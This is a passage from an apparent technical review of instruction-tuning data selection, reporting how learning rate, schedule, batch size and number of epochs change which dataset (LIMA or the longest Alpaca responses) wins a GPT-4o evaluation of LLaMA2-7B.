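Even with a fair evaluator, which dataset looks better can depend on the training settings. In *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data*, Moon, Seo and Lim (2025) trained LLaMA2-7B on LIMA and on the 1,000 longest Alpaca responses under 16 settings, combining two options each for the learning rate, its schedule, the batch size and the number of passes over the data. With GPT-4o as the evaluator, the longest Alpaca responses looked better under some settings and LIMA under others.

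Training settings mattered as much as the data. Of two models trained on LIMA with different settings, one beat the other on 146 of 180 test instructions, lost on 27 and tied on 7. Its winning score of 1.66 was higher than the 1.56 that TACOS scored against AlpaGasus.

Moon and colleagues surveyed ten studies that trained LLaMA2-7B on about 1,000 samples and found that seven used three passes over the data. In their own tests, fifteen passes worked much better. This is unsurprising because, at a batch size of 128, three passes over 1,000 samples update the model only about 23 times, while fifteen passes update it about 117 times. Three passes over all of Alpaca update it about 1,200 times. A study that fixes the number of passes and varies the size of the selection therefore also varies the amount of training.

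Moon and colleagues recommend finding good settings for each dataset and comparing the datasets under those settings. Under the best settings they found, the longest responses arguably beat LIMA, as Zhao and colleagues had reported. Searching for settings is practical when the selections are small. Training on 1,000 TACOS samples took He and colleagues 28.5 minutes, so trying 16 settings would take less than eight hours for each selection method.
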